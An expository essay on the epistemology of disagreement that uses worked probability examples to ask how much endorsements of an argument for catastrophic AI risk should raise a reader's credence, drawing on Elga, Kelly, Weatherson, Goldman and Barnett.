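As an illustration, suppose a reader gives the risk claim a 20% probability before reading the argument for it. (The earlier figure of 40% was for a reader who had already judged the argument.) The ideal reading of the argument favours the claim with probability 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. Each reader, including her, matches the ideal reading 70% of the time, and their errors are independent given the evidence. Endorsing the argument here means judging that it favours the claim, so someone could endorse it and still think the claim no more likely than not.

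The reader first updates on her own verdict that the argument favours the claim. She had a 62% chance of reaching this verdict if the claim is true (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and a 38% chance if it is false (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). The likelihood ratio is about 1.63, which raises her probability for the claim from 20% to 29%.

She then learns that another person has endorsed the claim. Both endorsements depend on the same evidence, so she can't multiply her odds by 1.63 again, as she could if they were independent. Instead, she has to work out the probability of getting both. It is 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.3², or 41%, if the claim is true, and 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.3², or 17%, if it is false. Together the two endorsements have a likelihood ratio of 2.41, which raises her probability that the claim is true to 38%. The second endorsement multiplies her odds by only 1.48, and a third multiplies them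 by 1.29. The table counts her own endorsement as the first.

| Endorsements | Ideal reading favours the risk claim | Risk claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 20% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% |
| 2 | 72% | 38% |
| 3 | 86% | 44% |
| 5 | 97% | 49% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | just under 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

The last column follows from the middle one, because endorsements give her evidence about the risk claim only by giving her evidence about the ideal reading. If she knew for certain that the ideal reading favoured the claim, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8/0.2, or 4. Her odds would go from 1:4 to 4:4, and she would believe the claim with probability 50%. If she knew that the ideal reading went against the claim, she would believe it with probability about 6%. Her credence is always an average of these two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each ideal reading is. Ten endorsements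 make her almost certain that the ideal reading favours the claim, which brings her credence almost to its ceiling of 50%.

If she had wrongly treated the ten endorsements as independent, she would have multiplied her odds by 1.63 ten times, a factor of about 134. She would then have been 97% sure of the claim instead of thinking it about as likely as not.

The 50% ceiling on her credence and the 80% ceiling on a majority's reliability come from the same evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 claims like this one, of which 200 are true and 800 are false, and a very large majority of readers follows the ideal reading each time. The majority endorses 160 of the true claims and 160 of the false ones, and it rejects the other 640 false claims. It is therefore right about 800 of the 1,000 claims, or 80%, but only half of the 320 claims it endorses are true. Most of its successes are correct rejections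 of false claims, which don't help someone judge whether an endorsed claim is true.

The ceiling on a person's credence therefore depends on where she started. The same evidence could raise one person's credence from 50% to 80% and another's from 5% to only 17%. Both could hear from a million endorsers and agree about what the argument supports, yet still disagree about the risk claim.

The endorsers also have prior beliefs of their own. Dietrich and List suggest that the ideal observer might start from an objective prior probability or from one that the whole group shares. In the debate about AI, it isn't obvious that either exists. Someone who already thought catastrophe likely may accept the claim after a lenient reading of the argument, while a sceptic may reject it even after a generous one. A reader who hears only the verdict can't easily separate a person's judgment of the argument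 from what that person already believed.

Agreement doesn't have to be unanimous to add evidence. In the formula that Dietrich and List derive for equally reliable jurors, the effect of a vote depends only on its margin, the number of votes for minus the number against. One endorsement and one rejection cancel out, so if the reader endorses the claim and the next person rejects it, she is back at 20%. Seven endorsements and three rejections have a margin of four, so they take her to 47%, the same as four endorsements with no rejections. Seventy endorsements and thirty rejections have the same percentage in favour, but their margin of forty takes her practically to the ceiling.

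Readers who are 70% reliable should split about 70 to 30. If thousands of them were unanimous, that would suggest something in the example was wrong. Perhaps the readers were more reliable than she thought, or nobody had counted the dissenters. A vote of 5,001 to 4,999 would be just as suspicious. The formula treats it as a margin of two and gives 38%, but anyone who saw such a vote should first doubt that each reader was 70% reliable.

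Counting names works less well if endorsers differ in skill. Suppose one person matches the ideal reading 90% of the time and two others match it 60% of the time. A majority vote among the three matches it 79% of the time, which is worse than the best reader alone. But someone who hears all three verdicts doesn't have to count them equally. The best reader's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9, while the other two together have 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, so they can't outweigh the best reader even when they agree with each other. To weight the verdicts this way, she needs some idea of how good each person is.

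### Beyond reasonable doubt

Dietrich and List apply their result to the legal standard of proof. Suppose a court convicts only if the probability of guilt, given the jury's votes, is above 95%. If the ideal reading of the evidence would make guilt only 90% likely, no jury vote could justify a conviction, not even a unanimous one from ten million jurors. In Condorcet's model, by contrast, a large enough unanimous jury could meet any standard short of certainty.

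In the running example, the reader's credence could never rise above 50%. To pass 95% from a starting point of 20%, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 76. If the ideal reading favours the risk claim 80% of the time when the claim is true, it would have to favour it only about 1% of the time when the claim is false. Lowering the second figure raises the ceiling much more than raising the first. Increasing the first from 80% to 100%, with the second still at 20%, would raise the ceiling only from 50% to 56%. Cutting the second from 20% to 10%, with the first still at 80%, would raise it to 67%. So it is more useful to ask how easily a strong argument for catastrophe could arise in a world where AI is safe than how many people find the argument strong.

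Jurors have to accept the ceiling because the law limits them to the evidence presented in court, but people thinking about AI can look for more. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of chemists who each run their own experiment to test whether a liquid contains some molecule. Each new chemist adds information, not just another interpretation of old information, so in principle there is no ceiling below certainty. But if the liquid's acidity disturbs every test in the same way, the experiments share a common cause and there is a ceiling again. More readers of the existing argument could not raise the ceiling, but a laboratory could by running a well-designed new test on an AI system.

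### Screening off as the limiting case

On the previous view, a reader who has judged the argument has nothing to learn from the endorsers. This model implies the same if she is a perfect reader. Her own verdict then matches the ideal reading, so she reaches 50% alone and stays there however many others endorse the argument.

The model also shows what happens as a reader gets close to perfection. Suppose she hears one endorsement from someone who is 70% reliable:

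- If she is 70% reliable herself, she goes from 29% to 38%.
- If she is 90% reliable, she goes from 42% to 46%.
- If she is 99% reliable, she goes from 49.1% to 49.6%.

Yudkowsky's equation is therefore a good approximation for someone who is very unlikely to have misread the argument. The value of another opinion shrinks steadily as the reader becomes more reliable, so there is no sharp line between readers who should listen to others and readers who should not.

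It also follows that a 70% reliable reader can't stay at 29% on the grounds that the argument has screened off the endorsements. She is at 29% rather than 50% only because she doubts that she has read the argument correctly, and the endorsements are evidence about whether she has.

How the list should affect the reader who judged the argument and arrived at 40% depends on why she chose that number. If she is sure that a faultless judge would conclude exactly 40%, she has no reason to change her estimate. But the argument may look stronger than that to her, and she may have lowered her estimate in case she overlooked a flaw. Then the agreement of careful readers should raise it towards what she would believe if she were sure there was no flaw.

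When shared habits of thought could lead a whole crowd to the same mistake, the crowd's agreement adds no more evidence than the verdict of one reader who is equally likely to make that mistake. In the earlier example, a very large crowd had a 10% chance of misreading the evidence because of its common training. Its endorsement takes someone with no verdict of her own from 20% to 42%, as would the endorsement of one reader who is 90% reliable. Someone with the same training as the crowd might make the same mistake, so she could not use her own reading to check theirs.

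### What agreement reveals about the endorser

A reader may learn something about an endorser from his endorsement even when she learns nothing new about the risk claim. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be skilled, matching the ideal reading 90% of the time, or guessing, matching it 50% of the time. On average he is 70% reliable, like the readers in the running example.

In the first case, a reader is certain that the argument is sound, meaning that its ideal reading favours the claim. She expects a skilled person to endorse the claim 90% of the time and a guesser to endorse it 50% of the time. If someone endorses it, the odds that he is skilled become 9 to 5, so her probability that he is skilled rises from 50% to 64%. Her probability for the risk claim stays at 50%, because she already knew that the argument was sound, which is all his verdict could have shown about it.

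Now suppose a reader has only her own 70% reliable verdict, and so thinks the argument is sound with probability 52%. An endorsement raises that to 72% and her probability for the risk claim from 29% to 38%, but it raises her probability that the endorser is skilled only from 50% to 51%. A skilled person is more likely than a guesser to endorse a sound argument and less likely to endorse an unsound one. Since she hardly knows whether this argument is sound, she can't tell much about his skill from his answer.

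Therefore, the more certain a reader already is about the argument, the less she learns about it from an endorsement and the more she learns about the endorser. Someone who is 90% sure that the argument is sound falls between the two readers. After an endorsement, she is 95% sure that the argument is sound and 62% sure that the endorser is skilled.

If he rejects the claim, the certain reader's probability that he is skilled falls to 17%, so that reader concludes he is probably guessing. The unsure reader's probability falls only to 49%, and she goes back to thinking the risk claim is 20% likely.

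The certain reader has reasoned correctly if she actually knows that the argument is sound. If she is only as reliable as everyone else, her mistake affects how she judges other people as well as the risk claim. On the next question, she will treat a person who agreed with her as about 76% reliable and a person who disagreed as about 57% reliable, although her only evidence for telling them apart is her own verdict. The unsure reader, who has heard the same opinions, will treat both as about 70% reliable.

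## The view that your own verdict is only one reading among many

The reader's own verdict filled the first row in the table of endorsements, but it could have filled any row, because everyone in the example matched the ideal reading 70% of the time and the formula treats all verdicts alike. This can be hard to accept, since the reader remembers working through the argument for the risk claim step by step but knows only that the other endorsers said yes. The third view holds that this difference gives her no reason to favour her own verdict.

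Kelly rejects the view but gives a comparison that shows its appeal. Two people check the temperature on their own thermometers, which have been equally reliable in the past. One reads 68 degrees and the other 72. It would be silly for the person who got 68 to believe it just because that thermometer is hers.

### Elga's rule

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues for the Equal Weight View with the example of a horse race. Two friends think they are equally good at judging close finishes, but one sees Horse A win and the other sees Horse B win. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right, she would have some evidence that she is the better judge, which is odd because she has learned only that they disagree. If she could be 70% confident each time, then after 25 disagreements she should be about 98% sure that she had been right in most of them, even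 though nobody had told her any of the results. Elga thinks the same goes for two people who judge a claim from the same evidence. Even if one of them is the better judge, they can't learn this by comparing verdicts.

His rule is that when someone learns of a disagreement, her confidence that she is right should equal the probability she would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of that kind. "Before" need not mean earlier in time, since a person who made up her mind years before she met her friend can still set her reasoning aside and ask what she would expect without it.

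The words "of that kind" allow her to take the circumstances into account. If she already thought that her friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of their disagreements in very hot weather, and it is very hot, she can be 80% confident in her own answer. She can also take into account how absurd the other answer seems. Elga discusses a case of Christensen's in which two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend can stand by $28 because she would have said beforehand that if she ever found the other's answer insane, the other was probably wrong. She can't include the detailed reasoning that led to her answer in the circumstances, because that would bring the disputed question back in.

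### A drug that affects reasoning

A person can have reason to distrust her own verdict even if nobody disagrees with her. Christensen imagines a volunteer who is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. She correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell her that they have given her a drug that badly impairs this kind of reasoning in 80% of people, who almost always get such puzzles wrong. Christensen thinks she should become much less confident in her answer. If the other 20% always get the puzzle right, someone who knew only that a drugged person had answered it would give that answer about a 20% chance of being correct, and on Elga's approach the volunteer should do the same. Rechecking the proof would not help much, because the drug could also affect her second attempt.

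The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, whose evidence strongly supports that she has enough gas to reach Hawaii. She then learns that there is a serious chance that a lack of oxygen has impaired her reasoning. It would be reckless to head out over the Pacific, which suggests that she should be less confident about the gas. But her oxygen supply has no bearing on how much gas is in the tank. Philosophers who say she should lose confidence have to explain why, and those who disagree have to explain why flying on seems so unreasonable. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, finds it highly plausible that people should lose confidence in such cases, but notes that attempts to say precisely how this works have run into problems.

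Some of the careful readers who disagree about the argument for AI risk must have misjudged it, even though no drug impaired their judgment. They probably feel much the same as those who judged it correctly.

### Dissent counts as much as agreement

In the running example, an endorsement and a rejection from equally reliable readers cancel out. If the risk claim is true, the probability of this pair of verdicts is

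0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%

If the claim is false, it is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%

The two opposing verdicts have a combined likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing a dissenter takes the reader from 29% back to 20%, her estimate before reading. It makes no difference which verdict is her own. If she would rise from 29% to 38% on hearing that an equally reliable reader agrees with her, she must therefore be prepared to fall to 20% on hearing that he disagrees.

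Philosophers often describe the Equal Weight View as splitting the difference. In Kelly's example, an agnostic who gives the existence of God 50% and an atheist who gives it 10% should both move to 30%. This works fairly well for the dissenter in the running example. If he also started at 20%, rejecting the argument took him to 13%, and the midpoint between 13% and 29% is 21%. But splitting the difference fails when people agree, because it treats their agreement as adding no evidence. Two readers who are both at 29% would stay there however many others joined them, whereas the calculation that counts verdicts takes them to 38%, and then towards 50% as more people agree.

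Elga says his view does not generally call for averaging, and he accepts that the number of people on each side matters. If someone gets one answer to an arithmetic problem and 99 people she considers equally good at arithmetic get another, he thinks she should become extremely confident in theirs. Critics object that a person's own careful thought should count for more than one hundredth of the total, but Elga disagrees. If 99 independent readers rejected the argument for the risk claim and only our reader endorsed it, her confidence in the claim would end up at about 6%, the lowest figure the shared evidence allows.

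Gregory Lewis's informal essay "In defence of epistemic modesty" brought similar ideas to readers outside academic philosophy. Lewis argues that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of their peers, and should often defer to people better placed to judge. He distinguishes how likely a claim seems to someone on their own assessment from how likely they think it is after taking other people's views into account. A researcher can therefore keep developing an unpopular argument that she finds convincing while acting on the consensus.

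In "Epistemic learned helplessness", Scott Alexander describes reading unorthodox accounts of ancient history and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing. He concluded that in fields he did not know well, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence for its conclusion. In the running example, he would be a reader with 50% reliability. His own endorsement would leave him at 20%, while ten endorsements from 70% reliable readers would still take him almost to 50%. This goes further than equal weight, because he would give his own verdict no weight.

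### What happens to the evidence

If the reader's verdict and the dissenter's cancel out, the reader still has the argument itself. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* presents this problem, which comes from Kelly, as a list of evidence. Two peers judge a claim from the same evidence, which in fact strongly supports it. The first judges the claim true and the second judges it false. The original evidence and the first person's judgment both favour the claim, and only the second person's judgment counts against it. So even if the two judgments have equal weight, the total evidence still seems to favour the claim.

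A defender of the Equal Weight View has to show that this list is wrong. One suggestion, which Weatherson attributes to Christensen, is that people should leave their own judgments out. The first person would then weigh the original evidence against her peer's judgment, and there is no reason to expect the two to balance. The second person would have the evidence and his peer's judgment on one side and nothing on the other, so he should firmly believe the claim he had rejected. Nobody has the intuition that people should respond this way in the thermometer or restaurant bill cases.

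Another suggestion is that a peer's dissent makes the original evidence worthless. But if the original evidence consists of a million smart people's opinions, one more person's dissent doesn't make those opinions worthless. And if a smart forecaster's opinion still counts as evidence after a peer dissents, then presumably so does the output of a successful computer model that predicts the same thing.

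Weatherson thinks the most promising defence is the thesis that judgments screen evidence. On this thesis, once someone has judged the evidence, the fact that she made that judgment carries all of its force, and the evidence itself adds nothing further. The list then has one judgment on each side. (This reverses the thesis that evidence screens judgments, which supports ignoring endorsements once one has judged the argument.)

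Weatherson argues that Elga needs the thesis for another reason. If the first person could still use the original evidence, she could see that her peer had misjudged it and conclude that he was not a peer after all, which Elga forbids. Christensen needs the thesis too. The volunteer's premises entail that Ferdinand is not a bull, and a drug can't change that. The drug threatens her conclusion only if her sole remaining support for it is her judgment that it follows.

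### Weatherson's objections and a reply

Weatherson thinks the thesis is false, and his first argument against it is a medical case. Helen, a doctor twelve hours into her shift, concludes that a patient in some discomfort should probably get 100 micrograms of a drug, although on some realistic explanations of the symptoms it would do harm. More tests would rule out those explanations, and a doctor just starting a shift would order them. But Helen knows that doctors this far into a shift are usually too cautious. She is an exception, though she has no reason to think so. If her judgment has replaced the medical evidence, she should apparently conclude that the drug is almost certainly right, since an overcautious doctor thinks it probably is, and prescribe it immediately. Weatherson calls this "a horrible breach of good medical practice".

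How much this shows depends on how overcautious the doctors are. Suppose Helen is 90% sure the drug is right, and doctors in her position who are 90% sure are right 95% of the time. Suppose also that nobody should skip the tests unless they are at least 99% sure. Correcting for her caution raises her confidence to 95%, so she should still order the tests. If such doctors were right 99.9% of the time, prescribing the drug immediately to a patient in pain would look much less like malpractice.

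However, the case weakens one argument for the thesis. Christensen describes a doctor who learns he has been awake for 36 hours and should have someone check a prescription he has written. Christensen takes this duty as a sign that the doctor should be less confident in the prescription. Weatherson thinks doctors have a special duty to avoid causing harm, which could require the check no matter how confident the doctor should be. Likewise, Aisha might be right to turn back even if she should still believe she has enough gas.

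Weatherson's other objection is a regress. If a person's judgment replaces her evidence, the judgment becomes her evidence. She will presumably make a new judgment from it, which should replace the first, and so on until she has nothing left to reason from.

One way out is to say that a rational judgment is one that a person would still endorse after taking into account that she had made it. Weatherson replies with a baseball fan who knows that she is slightly overconfident. Whenever her credence is *x*, the rational credence is

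*x* + sin(2π*x*)/50

If she is 75% confident that the home team will win, the formula lowers her confidence to 73%. But if it also applies to 73%, it lowers her confidence to 71%, then 69%, and so on down to 50%. It leaves only credences of 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged. This is clearly the wrong result if she knows that the home team is much stronger, since stronger teams usually win but sometimes lose. The regress could end after the first judgment, but Weatherson doesn't see why it should end there instead of at the original evidence.

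The best reply is that a measure of reliability applies only to a particular kind of verdict. The fan's formula describes her unaided hunches, so it applies to her hunch of 75%. Her corrected credence of 73% is not another hunch, and applying the formula to it would correct the same fault twice. If she learned that she also tends to overcorrect, that would be new information, and she could adjust for it once too. Similarly, the reader in the running example adjusts once for the fact that readers like her are right 70% of the time, and gets 29%. She doesn't need to discount that figure again, because it isn't another reading of the argument.

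On this reply, the evidence can still matter after the reader reaches a verdict. Her verdict is her estimate of the argument's true strength, so she can't count that strength separately. But she can consider how clear the argument was as well as whether it convinced her, since people miscount four pieces of fruit far less often than they misjudge a long philosophical argument. In the running example, equal weight needs only the weaker thesis that a person shouldn't count her verdict and the evidence behind it as two independent supports.

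Weatherson also applies the Equal Weight View to itself. Elga, Christensen and Richard Feldman accept it, while Kelly and Ralph Wedgwood do not. If these philosophers are peers, someone who accepts the view should apparently be only about 50% confident in it. But its critics would reject that compromise too, so splitting the difference with them again would lower her confidence to 25%, and further rounds would push it towards zero. Elga later answered that people should not defer in this way about how to respond to disagreement. That exemption looks rather convenient, although Weatherson himself came to see the argument as a problem for one motivation for the view rather than the view itself.

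### Kelly's middle position

Kelly agrees that verdicts are evidence, but he doesn't think they can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people with the same evidence give a hypothesis 80% and 20%, and the evidence actually supports 20%. Under the Equal Weight View, both should move to 50%, regardless of which of them judged the evidence well. Kelly finds another case worse. Two peers give a hypothesis 70% and 90% when their shared evidence supports only 30%. If they compare notes and settle on 80%, that opinion counts as rational under the Equal Weight View, even though all they have done is share their misjudgments.

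Kelly's Total Evidence View holds that the verdicts count alongside the original evidence. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and is practically certain of it. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently says it is unsound. They are mistaken, but she should still become less confident, because she can't be certain that the mistake is theirs. If only one colleague had objected, the proof would still have counted heavily in her favour.

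As more peers give independent verdicts, those verdicts make up a larger share of the total evidence. With enough of them, the original evidence hardly matters, and Kelly's view matches Elga's. Kelly even accepts that if a large number of reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, they would typically be reasonable to believe its conclusion once they learned that they had all reached it.

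The verdicts have this force only if people reach them independently. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford believed in an important distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, those true by definition and those true because of how the world is). Those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen didn't think this was an accident. Kelly says that if a student believes something because her teacher does, her belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's.

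In the running example, suppose the reader is 90% reliable and endorses the argument, which takes her to 42%. One dissenter who is 70% reliable brings her down to 34%. Three such dissenters who judged the argument independently bring her down to 17%, which is lower than where she began, even though each of them is less reliable than she is. But if two of the three were only repeating the first, she should stay at 34%.

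This calculation treats two readers who are both 70% reliable as equals, even if one of them happens to be right. Kelly, by contrast, thinks that someone who has judged the evidence correctly is typically better justified in trusting her judgment than someone who has misjudged it. His claim is plausible when a person can see exactly where someone else went wrong, as she often can with a sum. But he concedes that people get no warning when they make mistakes, and that good and bad reasoning can feel the same from the inside. His view therefore gives little practical guidance to a reader who can't tell which kind of reasoning she has done. For an argument with several debatable steps, she would do better to start from the reliability she would expect of anyone with her knowledge and training.

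### Grading others by one's own verdict

Critics say that the Equal Weight View is spineless, because thoughtful people disagree about almost every controversial question and the view seems to forbid firm opinions on any of them. Elga answers with the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about related questions: whether human beings have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of the related questions, even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, and need not give Beth's verdict the same weight as her own. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's disagreement should even make Ann more confident. Elga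 concludes that the people someone counts as peers on a controversial question tend to share that person's views.

Kelly points out that this makes the order in which people learn things too important. Ann ends up with the same information whether she hears first about her disagreements with Beth or about all the moral questions on which they agree. But if she hears about the disagreements first, she never counts Beth as a peer. If she hears about the agreements first, she does, and Elga's rule then forbids her to demote Beth when the disagreements emerge. Similarly, applying the Equal Weight View before updating on other evidence can give a different result from applying it afterwards, and *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) traces two unwelcome consequences of Elga's framework to this difference.

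Kelly is more willing to let people judge others by how they handle the very questions in dispute. In one of his examples, a student first takes a classmate to be her peer, but over a semester she comes to think his arguments are flimsy and his replies to objections are weak. Kelly thinks she can reasonably stop treating him as a peer if his arguments really are that bad, but not if she is too dogmatic to see their merits. Again, she may find it hard to tell which is true.

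A reader who finds the argument for AI risk convincing may think better of the people who endorse it and worse of those who don't. If she then cites the endorsers' good judgment as support for the argument, she counts her own verdict twice, once directly and once through her opinion of them.

The effect can be large. Suppose ten people judge the argument, each equally likely to be skilled or guessing, as in the earlier example. Five endorse it and five reject it. This even split should leave her credence in the risk claim at 29%. But if she first grades the ten by assuming her own verdict was correct, she will treat the endorsers as 76% reliable and the dissenters as 57% reliable. If she then counts the votes again with these weights, the five endorsers outweigh the five dissenters by about 77 to 1. She becomes 99% sure that the ideal reading favours the risk claim, and her credence in the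 claim rises to 49%, almost its ceiling. A reader who had rejected the argument could do the same with the same ten people and end up at 6%, and both readers would believe that the better judges agreed with them.

A reader can learn about people and arguments at the same time without making this mistake. If all ten people had independently endorsed the argument, she could be almost sure that the ideal reading favoured the claim, and she could also rate each endorser's judgment more highly. She could use these higher ratings on the next question, but not to reweigh the endorsements that produced them.

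A reader can more safely judge people by things that don't depend on the disputed answer, such as whether they describe opposing arguments fairly or have done well on questions that have since been settled. Judging them by related questions, as Ann judges Beth, is riskier. If a reader distrusts a critic for doubting that AI systems will have long-term goals, she is judging him by a step in the argument she wanted his help to assess.

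## Whether agreement that was selected or predictable counts

In the running example, ten endorsements were worth more than one because ten people had judged the argument separately. If nine of them had copied the tenth, the reader should have counted all ten as one verdict. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, quotes philosophers from both sides of the debate about disagreement who accept this principle. Elga calls it "completely uncontroversial" that another outside opinion should move someone only to the extent that it is independent of the opinions she has already counted. Kelly agrees, and in a passage that Alves and Posselt quote in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he adds that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

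People who endorse the risk claim rarely copy each other completely. More often, they have learned the same way of thinking about AI, or their names appear together because someone sought out people who agreed.

### Followers and the experts they choose

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a thousand followers add nothing to his word. Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. If X is one person's belief in a claim H, and Y is another person's belief in it, the two beliefs together have the likelihood ratio

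P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The fraction on the left is the likelihood ratio of X alone, and the fraction on the right is what Y adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether H is true or false, so both probabilities on the right are 1 and the fraction is 1. The fraction is still 1 if the follower takes up only 80% or 40% of the guru's opinions but is no more likely to take up the true ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second person adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. He could do this by running his own experiment, or by listening to the first person's reasons and testing them against objections that the first person never considered.

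Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. As Alves and Posselt explain his argument, sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record may rely on his forecast without checking it. They can be bad forecasters and still be good judges of forecasters, so their trust is a reason to believe him. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would know which colleagues to trust.

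Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and the expert who asserts it is equally likely to be skilled (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time). His assertion alone raises the claim's probability to 70%. Suppose also that a follower adopts the views of skilled experts 80% of the time and those of guessers 40% of the time, and otherwise stays silent. Learning that the follower has adopted this expert's view raises the probability to 77%. More followers like this can provide further evidence only that the expert is skilled, so they can't raise the probability above 90%.

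Coady's follower therefore passes Goldman's test, at least for a listener who is unsure how good the expert is. An expert who is right is more likely to be skilled, and a skilled expert is more likely to attract the follower. The same reasoning applies to Mark Beall, who signed the 2025 call because he thought it prudent to listen to AI researchers. His signature adds nothing for a reader who already knows how far to trust those researchers, but it may add a little for one who doesn't, provided that he is good at choosing whom to trust.

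Coady makes a similar case for rumours, arguing that people tend to pass on only what they find plausible. Alexandra objects that a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible, as anti-Semitic populations in medieval Europe did with the blood libel. He notes that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but workers usually include some people who know the facts, and someone who spreads false stories loses credibility. People who follow Hinton on AI may be good judges of who understands neural networks, but they have had much less opportunity to learn who is good at predicting catastrophes.

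### A million people with one method

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2013) goes further than Coady. Barnett explains her argument with the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at her classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other. If Chad copied Beth, the two-to-one majority seems worthless, but Lackey thinks this depends on how he copied. Chad's dependence is autonomous if he assesses Beth's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares her answer with what he already believes. In that case, his agreement adds support even though he got his answer from her. If he simply parroted her, his agreement adds nothing. Lackey can explain this without a principle about dependence, because someone who would repeat anything is irrational and so was never Anna and Beth's peer.

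Barnett points out that this explanation requires peers to be equally rational. If peers need only be equally accurate, a parrot is the peer of the person he copies, because they always give the same answers. He then describes a case in which everyone is both rational and accurate.

Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the way the chicken struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, while the millions judge it to be male. Barnett thinks an onlooker who knows all this, but can't use either method herself, should consider the two sexes equally likely. One method has failed on this chicken, and since the two are equally reliable, the head method alone must fail about as often as the strut method alone. Without Dawn's judgment, the onlooker should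 have been 90% confident that the chicken was male, whether she heard from one user of the strut method or from millions.

None of these people copied another, and each could have discovered the method alone. Barnett concludes that their opinions are dependent because anyone who knew about the shared method could have predicted that they would agree. On his account, one person's belief is completely dependent on another's if an observer could be certain in advance that the first person would hold it, given that the second did. The two beliefs together then provide only as much evidence as one. "In advance" means setting aside what people actually concluded, since otherwise all agreement would look predictable.

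This account can accept much of what Lackey says about Chad. If the cheating student knows that Chad assesses people before he copies them, but doesn't know how he assessed Beth, she learns something useful from his agreement, namely that he found Beth reliable. But if she already knows that Chad trusts Beth, his copied answer adds nothing, because she would have had just as much reason to believe Beth if Chad had missed the exam.

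Two researchers who have never met may both judge AI risk by treating an advanced system as an agent that pursues goals. If that approach leads predictably to the risk claim, a reader should count their two judgments as one. But people make mistakes in applying an approach. Suppose each user of the strut method reads the strut backwards 30% of the time, independently of the others. One user is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, while the majority of a very large crowd is right 90% of the time. The method's accuracy sets the ceiling on the majority's reliability here, as the quality of the shared evidence did earlier. Barnett's chicken-sexers never misread anything, so the first one already reaches the ceiling.

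Mistakes also give the crowd an advantage over Dawn, because the crowd has almost certainly applied its method correctly and Dawn may not have. If she too misreads her sign 30% of the time, the onlooker should be about 82% confident that the chicken is male, assuming that the sexes are equally common and the two methods fail independently. But increasing the crowd from a thousand people to a million makes almost no difference.

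### Agreement that was only partly predictable

Most agreement falls between copying and full independence. Suppose a cheating student sees that Beth and Chad have the same answer, and Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad always copies Beth, the student should be 83% confident in their shared answer. If he is equally reliable and works independently, she should be 96% confident, because they are both right with probability 25/36 and both wrong with probability 1/36. Suppose instead that Chad copies Beth's answer but checks it, finding half of her mistakes and never changing a correct answer. They are then both right with probability 10/12 and both wrong with probability 1/12, so when they agree, they are right 91% of the time.

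Chad's agreement can add no evidence even when he might have disagreed. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, and he is right 72% of the time, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six. Goldman's fraction gives the same result, because Chad agrees with Beth five times out of six whether she is right or wrong. So it matters whether a person was more likely to agree if the claim was true, as well as whether they might have disagreed.

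*Value of independence between experts* raises a related problem for the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's claimed proof that agreement makes a hypothesis more likely when the experts are more autonomous. The paper argues that independence alone can't make a group more reliable, and that any such proof must assume something about how the experts reason. For example, a chicken-sexer who abandoned the strut method and guessed from the feathers would be more independent of the others, but her opinion would be worth less.

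Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be between independent people. Barnett imagines that Beth and Chad are each still right five times out of six, but look for every opportunity to disagree. At the extreme, they disagree a third of the time and are never wrong together, so any answer they share must be correct. He admits that this is unrealistic. A milder version is plausible for people with complementary skills. An economist and a computer security specialist may go wrong at different steps of the argument for AI risk, which would make their agreement stronger evidence than agreement between two economists.

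In one of Barnett's examples, which resembles the AI case, Beth invents an argument and persuades Chad, while Anna has her own argument but has not yet tried it on anyone. How much Chad's agreement adds depends on how likely Beth was to persuade him with a good argument and how likely with a bad one. The readers in the running example accept a sound argument 70% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 7/3. If an eloquent speaker raised those figures to 95% and 85%, she would persuade more people, but each acceptance would multiply the odds by only 19/17.

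### A thousand names

Everyone who signs a statement has agreed to it, so the signatories' unanimity was certain in advance and can't be evidence of anything. Only facts that could have turned out differently can be evidence, such as how many people signed, who they were, and what share of the people asked to sign did so.

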